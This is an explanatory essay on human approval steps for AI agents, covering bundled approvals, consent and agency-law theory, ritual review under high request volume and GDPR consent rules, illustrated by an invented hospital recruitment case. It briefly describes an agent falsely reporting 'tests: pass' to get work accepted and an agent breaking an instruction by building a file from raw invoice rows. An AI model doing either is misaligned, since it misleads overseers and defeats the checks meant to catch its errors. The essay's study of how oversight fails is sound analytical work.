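# Consent and attribution in human approval steps for AI agents

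## What an approval step is and what one click can decide

An AI agent is software in which a language model plans and carries out a series of actions towards a goal that a person has set, such as repairing a program or arranging a trip. An approval step is a point where the agent must wait for a person's yes or no before it acts. Developers usually place approval steps before payments, deletions, outgoing messages and other actions that are hard to undo. A person can answer several questions with one yes, but may have the right to answer only some of them.

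There is no agreed definition of an agent. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) lists the usual features in its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026): some independent planning, decision-making and action over several steps. A concept paper from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), adds that people supervise these systems only to a limited degree.

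The language model inside an agent produces only text. To affect anything outside the conversation, it needs tools, which are functions run by other software that do things like search a database, edit a file, or send an email. A tool call is the model's request to run a tool with particular inputs, such as "send email" with an address and a message. Under the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to tools, each tool has a name and a specification of the inputs it accepts, and the model can call it without a person choosing it. Because the request and its execution are separate, a developer can put a pause between them.

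OpenAI's developer guide *Guardrails and human review* describes how an agent pauses for approval. The developer marks a tool as needing approval, for example one that cancels a customer's order. When the model calls that tool, the software records an interruption instead of running the tool, and saves the state of the work. The application approves or rejects the request, and the same run then continues from the saved state, possibly much later. OpenAI allows "a person or policy" to make the decision, so an approval does not guarantee that anyone looked at the request.

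Application designers decide much of the rest. The Model Context Protocol recommends that a human always be able to refuse a tool call and that applications show the call's inputs first, but it doesn't specify a particular screen. Designers also choose when the agent pauses for approval. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes one set of choices for a platform where agents help scientists run computing jobs. At the "approve" setting, the agent reads logs and edits the user's project files freely, but asks before it writes anywhere else in the user's home directory or submits a job. The designers require approval for writes outside the project because a change to the agent's own configuration could change its permissions.

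### The forms an approval can take

Most prompts ask about a single action. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) catalogues how they differ. Some display little more than "Allow this action?". Many print the raw command, which most people other than programmers cannot judge. Prompts about file edits may show the old and new text together. A plain prompt takes only yes or no, while others let the person correct the details of the action before approving it, or send back comments.

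A person can instead approve a plan before the work begins. Claude Code, a programming agent from Anthropic, has a mode in which it reads files and drafts a plan, and normally leaves the source code alone until the user accepts. The user can ask for more planning, accept the plan and check every edit, or accept it and leave later checks to a second model. By choosing the last option, the user both approves the plan and settles how closely anyone will watch its execution. A careful user might well want to make these decisions separately. The user can also accept the plan by pressing Shift+Tab at the approval prompt, though the same shortcut switches modes elsewhere.

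Other approval steps come at the end of the work, when a person approves the finished result. In *A-SAW* (2026), a workflow for writing software architecture documents, the agent submits every document as a draft, and people in different roles then sign it. The authoring architect vouches for the accuracy of the diagrams and the reasoning behind the decisions, and the chief architect or the system's owner approves the fit with the wider design. This suits documents because a draft can wait harmlessly until someone accepts it, whereas someone who reviews an email after it is sent can find a mistake but can't prevent it.

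A standing rule is an instruction (allow, ask or never) that a person sets for all later actions of a certain kind. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, compare these choices with the "Always", "Once" and "Never" options on mobile phones. People write some rules into settings and create others during a task. In one of OpenAI's developer kits, for example, a person who chooses "always_approve" approves both the action on the screen and future calls that nobody has seen yet. Wang and colleagues point out that each click of this sort expands what the agent may do without asking.

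In automated review, a model takes the person's place, so it is not strictly an approval step. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes how this works in Codex, its programming agent. Codex works inside a sandbox, an area with fixed limits on files and network access, and must ask before going beyond it. A separate reviewer agent reads a condensed record of the conversation and the exact request, then allows or refuses the action. OpenAI calls this "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant", because the same actions still need approval. Three refusals in a row, or ten within the last fifty reviews, end the agent's turn. The user can override a refusal to allow one retry of that exact action, but the reviewer may still refuse it.

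OpenAI's Codex sends approval prompts to the user by default. Anthropic now starts most interactive Claude Code sessions, in the terminal and in the VS Code editor, in "auto mode", where a second model reviews actions. Anthropic warns that auto mode does not guarantee safety and should not replace review of sensitive operations.

### An invented example: 4,200 invitations

Suppose a hospital's research office needs volunteers for a study of a diabetes treatment. The coordinator who runs the study day to day asks an agent to recruit them. The agent searches the hospital's patient records, selects 4,200 people and drafts an invitation. It then shows the prompt "Send 4,200 invitations?" with an "Approve" button, which the coordinator clicks.

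The click settles four judgements, which this hospital's rules give to different people.

| Judgement | Question | A way it could go wrong | Who may decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eligibility | Are these the right people? | The agent overlooked a medical reason for excluding some of them | The doctor who leads the study |
| Data use | May the office use their records to select them? | Nobody cleared treatment records for use in recruitment | The data-access committee |
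| Content | Is the message accurate and proper? | The subject line reveals a diagnosis | The study coordinator |
| Scale | Should 4,200 go out at once? | The study has 150 places and one telephone line | The head of the research office |

The four questions can have different answers. A well-chosen list may come from records that the office should not have searched, and a well-written message may go to far too many people. The click is therefore a bundled approval, a single yes or no that covers several questions whose answers may differ. Four yes-or-no questions have sixteen possible sets of answers, and only yes to all four supports sending the invitations as they stand. The office would learn little from a refusal, because it could reflect any of the other fifteen. A coordinator who objected only to the scale would have to block the whole mailing or approve all of it.

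On eligibility, the prompt covers only the people the agent selected. *Transparency as Answerability* (2026) describes the same limit in hiring, where recruiters may exercise real judgement over the candidates they see, but no human sees those who fall below an AI ranking's cut-off. Likewise, if the agent wrongly left out a patient, the coordinator could not add her to the list by answering yes or no.

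Approving data use is difficult partly because the prompt appears after the agent has already searched the records. Refusing would stop the messages but would not undo the search. Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, argue that each boundary in an agent's work needs its own authorisation. Their example is an assistant that prepares a report from approved records and sends it to a named recipient. The assistant needs separate permissions to read the records, pass them to an outside processing service and share the draft with a second agent for review, and the final delivery has its own conditions. In the hospital, opening a record for treatment, selecting people for research and giving their names to an outside mailing company would each need separate permission.

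The coordinator also cannot notice the problem from the prompt. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) observe in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* that an approval prompt shows only the next step, while the facts needed to judge it may come from several steps earlier. In their example, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file, then asks to send that file to the auditor. The tool, recipient and file name all look right, but the agent broke the instruction by building the file from raw rows. The prompt "Send 4,200 invitations?" likewise doesn't show which records the agent opened or what it took from them.

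Only the judgement about content belongs to the coordinator, but the prompt does not show the message. The prompt is slightly more informative about scale, since it gives the number of recipients, but it leaves out how many places the study has and how many replies the office can handle.

### Authorisation, consent and authority

Authorisation is permission for an agent to act, from someone entitled to give it. Zhou and Zhang treat it as a delegated part of the user's authority, within limits that the organisation sets, so people cannot pass on more authority than they hold. The coordinator's click can authorise the wording of the invitation but not the use of the records. The agent's access to the database does not authorise that use either, because access establishes only what the agent is able to do.

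Consent is a person's agreement to something that affects their own rights, data or interests. Here it is for the 4,200 patients to give, and an approver cannot automatically give it for them. A yes from the data-access committee would be authorisation rather than consent, and whether the hospital could lawfully proceed on that alone is a separate question. A patient who accepts the invitation and joins the study consents to take part, but her consent does not cover the earlier search that found her.

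Formal authority is the recognised right to make a decision, whether or not the holder understands it. Effective authority is that right together with the information, time and power needed to change or refuse the action. The coordinator has formal but not effective authority over the content, because the draft isn't on the screen and the coordinator can't edit it. The committee has formal but not effective authority over data use, because it is never asked. The coordinator has no right to approve the data use but can, in practice, stop the mailing by not clicking.

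Effective authority also depends on the capacity to understand a decision well enough, in the time available, to answer for it. Spending even ten seconds on each of the 4,200 records would take nearly twelve hours. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) offers a useful test, which is whether the person who adopted a recommendation exercised "a judgement or a reflex" and could in fact have overridden it. There is reason to doubt that approvals pass this test, because in practice people approve almost everything that agents put to them.

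### Attribution and accountability

Attribution means establishing which person, organisation or system made which part of a decision. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* separates prediction, recommendation, decision and execution, and attaches a different responsibility to each. The hospital's agent predicts which patients fit the study, recommends a list and carries out the mailing, while the coordinator's click is supposed to supply the decision. Even that division is coarse, because the agent was interpreting criteria that the lead doctor wrote. The agent also drafted the message that the coordinator let through, and whoever designed the approval prompt determined what the coordinator would see.

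*Redrawing the AI Map* (2026) makes a similar distinction in purchasing. A company can have software score the risk of dealing with a supplier, but approving the supplier is an organisational decision, and named people and committees are responsible for it. On that view, the agent's list of 4,200 is closer to a score than to a decision, and someone with the right to approve it still has to do so.

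Accountability is the obligation to explain a decision to someone who can question it and impose consequences. It need not fall on whoever made the decision. The hospital may have to answer to patients for a search that software carried out and no employee reviewed. IMDA insists that humans remain accountable for agents, and it warns that responsibility can become diffuse when many parties are involved. Organisations sometimes use a rule to assign responsibility. In *A-SAW*, "signing is what transfers responsibility", which is reasonable when each signer has the right and the knowledge to make the judgement they sign for. If the same rule applied to the hospital's single button, the coordinator would have to answer for the use of the records, a decision they had no right to make and no evidence to assess.

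### What the log line records

Suppose that the agent's log afterwards contains the entry "approved by coordinator, 14:02". If the log is accurate, the software reached an approval step, and at 14:02 it accepted a yes under the coordinator's name or role. The entry leaves a good deal open:

- whether a person answered, or a standing rule or automated reviewer did so under the coordinator's account
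- which person it was, if several people share the role
- what the screen displayed, and for how long before 14:02
- which of the four judgements the person meant to make, and which of them they had the right to make
- whether they could have edited or refused the mailing
- whether the invitations that went out were the ones awaiting approval.

The missing evidence is a common problem. *Guarded Commits* (2026) notes that many organisations handle approvals in a system outside the one that runs the work, so the log may keep the outcome but not the material the person reviewed. A mismatch between the approved and the sent invitations calls for binding, a technical link that makes an approval valid only for the exact action and evidence reviewed. A related question, which Booth and colleagues list as still open, is how to tie an agent's actions to a human's authorisation so firmly that nobody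 can later deny it. This property, which security engineers call non-repudiation, would help prove that the coordinator approved this mailing, but it would not give the coordinator any right over the patient records.

*Who Can Say No?* (2026), which concerns decisions to release and scale up advanced AI systems, proposes a much fuller record. It would name the people behind the evidence, anyone who objected in advance (with their objections) and the person who made the decision. It would also note whether the decision could still be halted or reversed, and the outcome. The hospital's entry covers only one of these items, who made the decision, and only partly. Separate approval records for each judgement would also show a blank for data use, because nobody asked the committee about it.

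## Theories of consent and responsibility

Theories of consent and authority address how much an approval permits. Philosophers and lawyers developed them long before software had approval steps. Whether the approver is responsible for the result is a separate question that depends on what they knew and what they could have changed.

### What consent changes

Consent lifts a duty that a particular person would otherwise owe, such as the duty not to open someone else's post. In *Consent*, Dougherty calls this permissive consent because it "releases people from duties". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* adds that a person consents to an act under a certain description. A patient who lets a doctor examine him for cancer has agreed to the doctor's touch only as part of that examination. The description also matters on an approval screen, where someone might agree to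 "send the file to the auditor" but object to "send the auditor every customer's invoices", even though both describe the same tool call.

In medicine, valid consent must be informed, voluntary and competent. Philosophers disagree about whether informed consent requires understanding. *Understanding, Communication, and Consent* holds that a competent person acting freely must also understand what she is authorising. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a rival view that a fair opportunity to understand is enough, so a patient who doesn't bother to follow a doctor's clear explanation may still give valid consent. Doctors need not explain a procedure to a patient who specialises in it, which suggests that understanding is the aim. Yet it seems wrong to leave serious risks off a consent form merely because the complete form is too long to follow, so disclosure may have some value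 of its own. An office worker who approves a raw computer command shown in a prompt doesn't give valid consent on either view, because she neither understands the command nor has a fair chance to.

Even a readable prompt must leave things out. Medical law has three tests for what a doctor must disclose: what professionals usually mention, what a reasonable patient would want to know, and what this particular patient would want to know given her own aims. Prompts that list a tool's name and inputs follow something like the professional test. When an agent asks to send a message, a reasonable user would probably care more about who receives it and whether she can take it back.

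Most philosophers say that consent is coerced only if someone threatens to make the person seriously worse off than she is or should be. Losing an agent's help after refusing its request doesn't meet that definition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a harder case, in which a doctor asks her patient to join a study she runs, and he fears worse care if he declines. If his fear is well founded, medical ethicists have usually considered his consent invalid, even without an explicit threat. An employee who must approve requests quickly to meet a target is in a somewhat similar position.

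Competence is the general ability to make decisions of the relevant kind. A competent adult may still lack the time or access needed to judge a particular request. Refusal also has to meet a lower standard than consent. If a patient refuses an operation because he misunderstands it, and there is no time to correct him, doctors still may not operate on him by force. By the same reasoning, an approver's refusal can reasonably stop an action even if the approver is confused, although a confused approval should not start one.

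### How far a yes extends

Valid consent has a scope, which Dougherty (2021), in *The Scope of Consent*, defines as the range of actions that the person permits. Suppose a user tells an agent that it may clear out her inbox, meaning that it should archive newsletters, and it deletes everything older than a year. If her intention determines the scope, she never permitted the deletions. *Consent Does Not Require Communication* (Alexander, Hurd and Westen, 2016) defends the idea behind this answer, that consent is an attitude and can exist without being expressed. Others hold that the scope depends on what she successfully communicated. Dougherty argues instead that it depends on certain evidence about how to interpret her consent.

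An intention is hard for others to check. In a dispute over an agent's work, the usable evidence would be the wording of the request, the user's earlier instructions and whatever the screen displayed, so Dougherty's account is more practical. However, the attitude view most simply explains why a click made from habit, without thought about the request, can seem like no consent at all.

Some permissions don't specify a particular act. Medical ethicists usually object when a patient gives a doctor blanket permission, and prefer specific consent as treatment goes on. However, since 2018 US federal rules have let people who donate blood in a trial authorise its use in any future trial. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, waivers are easier to accept when the patient can revoke them, for example when she asks the doctor to decide for her unless she says otherwise. An "always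 allow" setting resembles such a waiver, and is easier to defend if the user can find it and switch it off.

### Whose consent is missing

These theories assume that the person consenting holds the right in question, but an approver often does not. When a user approves her agent's plan to publish a group photograph, she can permit the use of her own picture but not her friends'. In *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure*, Pattison, Boulos and colleagues (2026) state the underlying principle that a delegate exercises the principal's existing entitlement and gains no new one. They use this principle to argue that websites should ordinarily admit a user's agent wherever they admit the user.

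Two parties can hold rights over the same act. Pattison and colleagues describe Amazon's lawsuit against the AI company Perplexity, in which an early ruling pointed towards requiring permission from both the user and the platform before an agent may enter. Under that standard, the user's approval alone would not be enough.

Sometimes another person may properly decide for those affected. A patient who cannot decide for herself, for example, may have a proxy or instructions she signed in advance. The proxy's right comes from an appointment or a legal rule, and being the person at the keyboard does not confer it. Presumed consent is a weaker basis. It can mean that a person has probably agreed, which is not credible if nobody asked her. It can also mean that she would have agreed if asked, which may be a good reason to act but is not consent.

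Not every action needs consent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that studies of anonymised health records may not, because their main risk is a data breach, which few patients could assess. Legal and technical safeguards, with democratic decisions about the remaining risk, might protect patients better than a consent form would. This reasoning does not cover the hospital's recruitment search, which picked out identifiable patients. Where consent is unnecessary, someone still has to justify the action on other grounds, and the approver may have no standing to do that either.

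### Acting for someone else: the model of agency law

Agency law is a detailed theory of how one person's act can count as another's. Lawyers call the person who acts the "agent" and the person they act for the "principal"; this paragraph uses "representative" instead of "agent" to avoid confusion with software. According to the American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law, Third, Agency* (2006), an influential summary of American rules, the representative acts on the principal's behalf and under the principal's control, and both must agree to this. Kleinberger's *Agency, Partnerships, and LLCs* (2011) points out that a computer program cannot be an agent in this sense. The rules therefore apply directly to an employee who approves actions for an employer, but only by analogy to the software.

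A representative has actual authority when they reasonably believe, from what the principal has said or done, that the principal wants the act. Courts judge this by outward signs. Kleinberger's example is Henry II's outburst about Thomas Becket, which four barons took as an instruction to kill the archbishop. In his analysis, they were the king's agents whatever the king privately meant. Open Casebook's *Agency Law* (2025), a teaching text, gives the example of an assistant sent out with five dollars for a coffee, who probably has no authority to buy a $12,000 espresso machine on the employer's account. Authority also extends to steps that the task requires, such as buying petrol on a long delivery run.

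*Koricic v. Beverly Enterprises*, a 2009 Nebraska Supreme Court decision reprinted by Open Casebook, involved something close to a bundled approval. Frank Koricic had signed medical papers for his elderly mother for years, with her agreement. When she entered a nursing home, he signed the admission papers without reading them or discussing them with her. One was an agreement to settle disputes by arbitration instead of in court, which stated that admission did not depend on it. The trial court held that his authority extended to this agreement. Although he had signed everything in one sitting, the supreme court considered the optional agreement separately and reversed, because he had authority to sign only what admission required.

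Apparent authority protects outsiders who reasonably believe, because of something the principal did, that someone has authority to act for the principal. That person's own assurance is not enough. A company that gives an employee a purchasing title and an approval account may have to honour an order that the employee had no internal right to place. It may remain liable for further orders even after it withdraws the employee's permission, for as long as outsiders can reasonably believe that the permission continues. Apparent authority affects only the principal's dealings with outsiders. If a printing company reasonably believes that a manager can order a mailing, the employer may have to pay the bill, but this does not give anyone permission to use the recipients' data.

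### Approving after the fact

Approval before an act confers authority, while approval afterwards is ratification. DeMott's *Ratification* describes this as the principal's agreement to be bound by an earlier unauthorised act, with the same effect as if the authority had existed all along. One approval step can raise both issues. For example, an agent that asks before sending a report may already have gathered the data without permission. Approving the request authorises the agent to send the report, but ratifying the data gathering would take a separate decision.

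DeMott, who was the Restatement's Reporter, places ratification towards the demanding end of the law's requirements for consent. A principal can give a representative broad authority in advance without approving each deal, but to ratify a deal afterwards, she must know all the material facts, and it must be clear what she is agreeing to. In *Siener v. Zeff*, a lawyer settled an injured client's claim for $25,000 without permission and disappeared with the money. The client recovered the same sum from a fund that protects lawyers' clients, and the insurer argued that by keeping it he had ratified the settlement. The court refused to conclude this without further investigation, because nothing the client signed had indicated that taking the fund's money would ratify the settlement. The Ninth Circuit's *Ratification*, a model jury instruction from a US federal appeals court, likewise requires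 "a conscious and affirmative decision" made with full knowledge of the relevant events.

Under an exception in section 4.06 of the Restatement, a principal who knows that she lacks the facts and ratifies anyway takes the risk. The Ninth Circuit's *Kristensen v. Credit Payment Services Inc* (2018) gives the example of a principal who knows that a chandelier came out of an old building and accepts her representative's purchase without inspecting it. She is bound by the purchase even if the chandelier needs expensive rewiring. In the actual case, Flemming Kristensen had received an unlawful text message advertising loans. The marketing company Click Media had hired the sender under a contract that allowed text messages and required the sender to obey the law. The court held that Click Media had not ratified the texts, because the company did not know that they were unlawful and knew nothing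 that would have led a reasonable person to investigate.

An approver's responsibility depends on how the prompt describes the action. Someone misled by a tidy but incomplete summary has a better excuse than someone who clicks on a bare "Allow this action?", even though she was shown more. She may have had no reason to look further, whereas the other approver knew that she hadn't seen the details.

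*Kristensen* also shows how ratification differs from consent. The statute required prior consent from the message's recipient. If Click Media had ratified the texts, it would have become liable for them, but they would still have lacked Kristensen's consent.

Section 4.07 prevents a principal from ratifying only part of a transaction. DeMott explains the rule as fairness to the other party, who would otherwise be bound by a contract they never agreed to while the principal kept only the attractive parts. Most of the legal systems she compares share the rule, though Dutch law may oblige the other party to accept a partial ratification to limit its losses. A principal who ratifies a contract also takes on the legal consequences of any false statements that secured it. The rule does not extend beyond the transaction. *Agency* (2019), a set of North Carolina jury instructions from the UNC School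 of Government, notes that ratifying one act does not require ratifying an entirely different one.

None of this justifies a single "Approve" button. An outsider who has made a single bargain has good reason to insist on all of it, but before an agent acts there is usually no bargain to protect. The approver can therefore accept a message's wording but cut the number of recipients without wronging anyone.

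### Four judgements in one click

Bundling also loses information. One bit is the information in a yes-or-no answer when yes and no are equally likely. If all 16 possible sets of answers to the hospital's four questions were equally likely, a full set would carry 4 bits, while the click would carry about 0.34 bits on average.

In practice the sets of answers are not equally likely, since most requests are probably fine. Suppose instead that each judgement is yes nine times in ten, independently of the others. Then 66% of requests deserve approval, and about 85% of justified refusals come from a single objection. That objection is equally likely to concern any of the four judgements, so whoever has to repair the request still doesn't know which one led to the refusal.

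Only one set of answers supports an approval, so it seems more informative, but it implies four judgements only if the approver considered all four questions. If she considers each with probability 0.7, independently, she considers all four with probability 0.7⁴, or 24%. Among the requests she approves, the share is lower, because she cannot object on a question she never considers. If each question she considers gives her a reason to refuse one time in ten, she has considered all four in 21% of her approvals.

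The 0.7 is an assumed value chosen for illustration, and the assumption of independence matters as much as the number. If the approver reads either the whole request or none of it, the chance that she considers all four questions rises from 24% to 70%. If she checks different things on different occasions, that chance can fall to zero, because skipping each question 30% of the time is enough for her to skip at least one every time. If she considers each question independently, she would have to consider each one more than 97% of the time to consider all four in 90% of cases.

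### When several people review the same request

More reviewers can make a single vote harder to interpret. For example, three people might review a request and each object to a different part of it.

| Reviewer | Eligibility | Data use | Content | Scale | Whole request |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| B | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| C | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
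| Votes in favour | 2 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

A majority of a group can accept each part of a conclusion even when most members reject the conclusion itself. Legal theorists call this the doctrinal paradox because it can arise in a court with several judges. For example, two of three judges may find that a contract was valid, and a different pair may find that the defendant broke it. Only one judge then believes both and would hold the defendant liable.

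The reverse, a majority for the whole request but not for one of its parts, cannot happen if each reviewer accepts the whole only when they accept every part. Everyone who votes for the request then also accepts the data use, for example, so the data use has at least as many supporters. But it can happen if reviewers weigh their objections against other considerations. Two of the three might dislike the data use and still click "Approve" because the project is urgent. The request would pass, and nobody could tell from the votes that a majority objected to part of it.

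The paradox need not be rare. If each of three reviewers independently accepts each of four parts with probability 0.8, a majority accepts every part in 64.5% of cases, but a majority accepts the whole request in 36.6%. A majority for the whole guarantees a majority for every part, so the paradox occurs in the difference, 27.9% of cases.

Voting part by part isn't obviously better, since it would approve a request that all three reviewers think should be stopped. Majority voting may be the wrong method when different people have the right to decide different questions. Suppose that A is responsible for eligibility, B for data use and C for content. Each objects to their own part, and the request stops. Now suppose that the reviewers hold the same opinions and only their responsibilities change, so that A is responsible for data use, B for content and C for eligibility. Each approves their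 own part, and the request goes ahead.

### Who has to answer

Even if the record establishes who approved what, someone may still have to explain the decision later. In 2007, the political scientist Mark Bovens defined accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, meaning whoever can question the actor, judge the answer and impose consequences. Hill (2026), in *Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments*, sees an advantage in this definition because it does not treat accountability as a substance that simply remains with the human after automation. The definition requires asking who owes an account, to whom, and for which conduct.

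A single approval can raise several questions of responsibility. A nurse who approves an agent's change to a drug order may have to answer to her employer for whether she followed its procedure, and to her professional body for her clinical judgement. If the screen left out the dose, the company that designed it is also answerable for the omission, provided someone is in a position to ask for an explanation.

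Blame for an automated system's failure can fall on the nearest human operator, even one who had little control over it. In 2019 the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish called that operator's position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. By absorbing the blame, the operator can protect the technology's reputation. Hill draws on this idea to warn against concentrating blame on a visible operator when others have effective control. An approval step makes that mistake easy because it attaches a named person's approval to an action that other people largely shaped.

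*Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues, 2026) argues that for their role to be more than nominal, overseers need the causal power to intervene, enough access to understand the situation, authority to act, and procedures for escalating and repairing problems. The paper reports a three-day workshop of thirty experts in Valencia, so this list is informed opinion that the workshop did not test. It also identifies a practical obstacle, which is that another company may control the logs an overseer needs.

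### The responsibility vacuum

Romanchuk and Bondar (2026), in *The Responsibility Vacuum*, argue that once requests arrive fast enough, no individual approver can meet such conditions. Their setting is a software team in which agents write code, automated tests check it and a person approves each change. They define a responsibility vacuum for a decision *D* as follows, where *E* is any person or other entity:

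Vacuum(*D*) ⇔ Occurred(*D*) ∧ ∀*E*: ¬(Authority(*E*, *D*) ∧ Capacity(*E*, *D*))

A decision was made, but nobody had both authority over it and the capacity to understand it. Authority here means formal authority over a decision that is irreversible or binds outsiders. Capacity requires being able to work out, in the time available, what went into the decision, how the system processed those inputs and how it could fail.

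The argument compares *G*, the number of decisions that arrive for approval per hour, with *H*, the number that a person can properly verify in that time. While *G* is no greater than *H*, the reviewer can understand each decision. *G* can grow as a company runs more agents in parallel, but *H* grows at best in line with the number of reviewers. Once *G* exceeds *H* by some factor *τ*, verification stops working as a basis for decisions. People still approve and refuse, and the log looks the same, but their answers no longer depend on understanding. Romanchuk and Bondar call this ritual review.

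After a failure, an investigator can trace a decision back through each step without finding anyone who understood it. The reviewer relied on the test results, which were based on the agent's own report. Romanchuk and Bondar give a schematic example in which a program accepts work if the agent's output contains the text "tests: pass", whether or not the agent ran the tests.

Romanchuk and Bondar expect the usual remedy, more automated testing, to make the problem worse. A green tick takes less effort to check than the code, so a reviewer short of time will look at ticks and gradually become less familiar with the code. This is plausible, but they offer no measurements. A good test can also replace part of the reviewer's work, which would raise *H*. They accept that better tools may move the threshold, but maintain that a large enough *G* will always exceed it.

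### Forty requests an hour

A reviewer who receives 40 requests an hour (*G* = 40) and needs six minutes to verify each one (*H* = 10) has 90 seconds per request, a quarter of the time she needs. If she verified each one properly, the queue would grow by 30 an hour and hold 240 requests, or 24 hours of work, by the end of an eight-hour day. She can keep up only by deciding most requests on some other basis, such as the green tick.

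It is still unclear whether she has reached Romanchuk and Bondar's threshold. *G* is four times *H*, so she is well past it if *τ* is 2 but has not reached it if *τ* is 5. They assume that a threshold exists and do not measure it, arguing that their conclusion requires only its existence. If it exists, individual review must fail at some volume, but this does not show that any particular workplace has reached that volume.

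They also claim the failure is sudden, a "phase transition" after which no partial verification is possible. This may not hold when a request contains separable questions. Suppose the six minutes consist of four judgements of 90 seconds each. The reviewer then has time to make one of them properly for every request. Four people could keep up if each made one of the judgements for every request, but they would have no slack, since 40 judgements of 90 seconds fill exactly an hour. Giving each person a quarter of the requests would take the same labour, but dividing the work by judgement lets each question go to someone entitled to decide it.

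If she verifies ten of the forty requests fully and approves the rest without checking them, only those thirty decisions fall into the vacuum. If two of the forty are faulty and she picks her ten at random, she has a 44% chance of examining at least one faulty request. She would do better to pick the requests that could cause the most harm, if she can recognise them in time.

The formula also misses some empty approvals. Romanchuk and Bondar define capacity as what a person could do, so a reviewer who has plenty of time and authority but approves requests without reading them leaves no vacuum, even though her review is just as much a ritual. Reducing the number of requests would give her the opportunity to understand them, but she might not take it.

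### Answering for a policy instead

People often answer for decisions they did not examine one by one. A bank's head of lending approves the rules for small loans and is responsible for the results without reading each application. Hill argues more generally that an executive may have already exercised authority over automated decisions by approving their objectives, thresholds and permissions. Reconstructing every operation of a model would not be feasible for the executive, or necessarily informative. In Hill's account, the executive needs an adequate explanation of the important premises, the unresolved limitations and who has the right to intervene.

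Romanchuk and Bondar's argument assumes that each decision needs an individual approval and that nobody is responsible for decisions in batches. But one of their solutions is to make someone responsible for the outcomes of a whole batch or system. The others are to limit the number of requests, which gives up much of the benefit of automation, or to let the system decide and hold the organisation liable.

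Agency law partly supports Hill. Under the American Law Institute's rules, a principal can consent to a specified type of transaction even when her representative has a conflict of interest, if such transactions could reasonably be expected in the ordinary course of the relationship. The representative must normally disclose the material facts, but the principal may say she doesn't wish to know them. Under this rule and the rule about knowingly ratifying in ignorance, a person can be liable for something she never understood. The conflict with Romanchuk and Bondar is partly about the word "responsibility". They use it to mean the ability to stand behind a decision because one understands it, but a court can hold someone liable who lacks that ability.

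Someone who answers for a policy also needs capacity, which in this case means understanding the policy. The owner of a policy covering the forty requests an hour would need to know how often the agent makes mistakes, how much harm those mistakes do and how to stop the agent. If she verified ten random requests an hour, she would make 80 checks a day. If none turned up a fault, she could be about 95% confident that the fault rate was below 4%. A rate just under 4% would still mean about a dozen faulty decisions among the day's 320 requests.

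Those figures would help her answer a board that asked whether the policy was sensible, but would be of little use in answering a customer who asked why the agent had sent her address to a stranger. On Bovens's definition, the board and the customer are different forums, and they are asking about different conduct.

The owner also depends on what other people tell her about the system. Hill uses the term "qualification attrition" for the loss of assumptions and doubts as analysis passes from one person or system to the next. In his example, an analyst finds with moderate confidence that an option performs best if demand stays above a certain level and a particular supplier remains available. By the time the finding reaches the executive, it has become "analysis identifies Option A as optimal", even though every summary along the way may have been reasonable. Hill offers this as a theory to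 test and has no data on how often it happens. Where it happens, an executive could approve a standing rule without learning that it depended on one supplier, and would have no reason to reconsider the rule when that supplier closed.

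## Statutes and court rulings

Legislators and courts have settled some questions about approval in particular settings. The strictest rules on what a single act of consent may cover come from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has governed the use of personal data in the European Union since 2018. Those rules concern consent from the people whose data an organisation uses, who are usually not the people approving an AI agent's actions.

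### One yes for several purposes

Article 4(11) of the GDPR defines consent as a "freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous" sign of a person's wishes about data relating to them. When a form or contract also covers other matters, Article 7(2) requires the controller (the organisation that decides why and how to use the data) to make the request for consent clearly distinguishable from the rest and to put it in plain language. Any part of the form or contract that breaches the regulation does not bind the person who signed it.

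Two recitals of the GDPR, which guide courts but do not bind them, deal with when one consent can cover several operations. Under recital 32, one consent can cover every operation that serves the same purpose, but if there are several purposes, people must consent to each. A publisher could therefore ask once for permission to store an email address, sort it by interest and send a monthly newsletter. Under recital 43, consent is presumed not to be free if people cannot agree separately to different operations where separate consent would be appropriate.

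In its 2020 guidelines on consent, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national regulators, applied these rules to a hypothetical shop. The shop asks customers, in one request, to accept marketing emails and to let it share their details with other companies in its group. The EDPB considers that consent invalid for both purposes because customers could not accept one and refuse the other.

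*Planet49* (2019) concerned a German company's online lottery, whose entry page had a pre-ticked box that allowed advertising cookies. The EU Court of Justice held that pressing the button to enter the lottery did not show consent to the cookies. By the same reasoning, a traveller who tells an agent to book a hotel has not agreed to let it pass her travel history to an advertiser, even if the approval prompt mentions both.

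The EDPB acknowledges in its guidelines that separate requests can cause "click fatigue", in which people meet so many requests that they stop reading them. It leaves controllers to find a remedy. Recital 33 relaxes the requirement for specificity in scientific research, where people may consent to an area of research because nobody can yet describe every study.

### Why an employee's click is not the patients' consent

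Consent under the GDPR has to come from the person the data is about, or from someone with a legal right to act for them. In *Orange România* (2020), a telephone company kept copies of its customers' identity documents and cited contracts stating that the customers had agreed. The Court of Justice held that such a contract could not prove consent if the company itself had ticked the box before the customer signed. Those customers had at least signed a contract, whereas the 4,200 patients in the invented hospital example saw nothing before the agent searched their records.

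If that hospital were in the EU, it would be the controller, and the coordinator would handle data on its instructions under Article 29. The coordinator's click would be an internal decision of the hospital. That decision could be lawful without consent, which is only one of six legal grounds for using personal data. Health data also need an exception under Article 9, such as the one for research that EU or national law provides for. The hospital would have to identify its ground and its exception and be able to demonstrate both, and an entry reading "approved by coordinator" would not do that.

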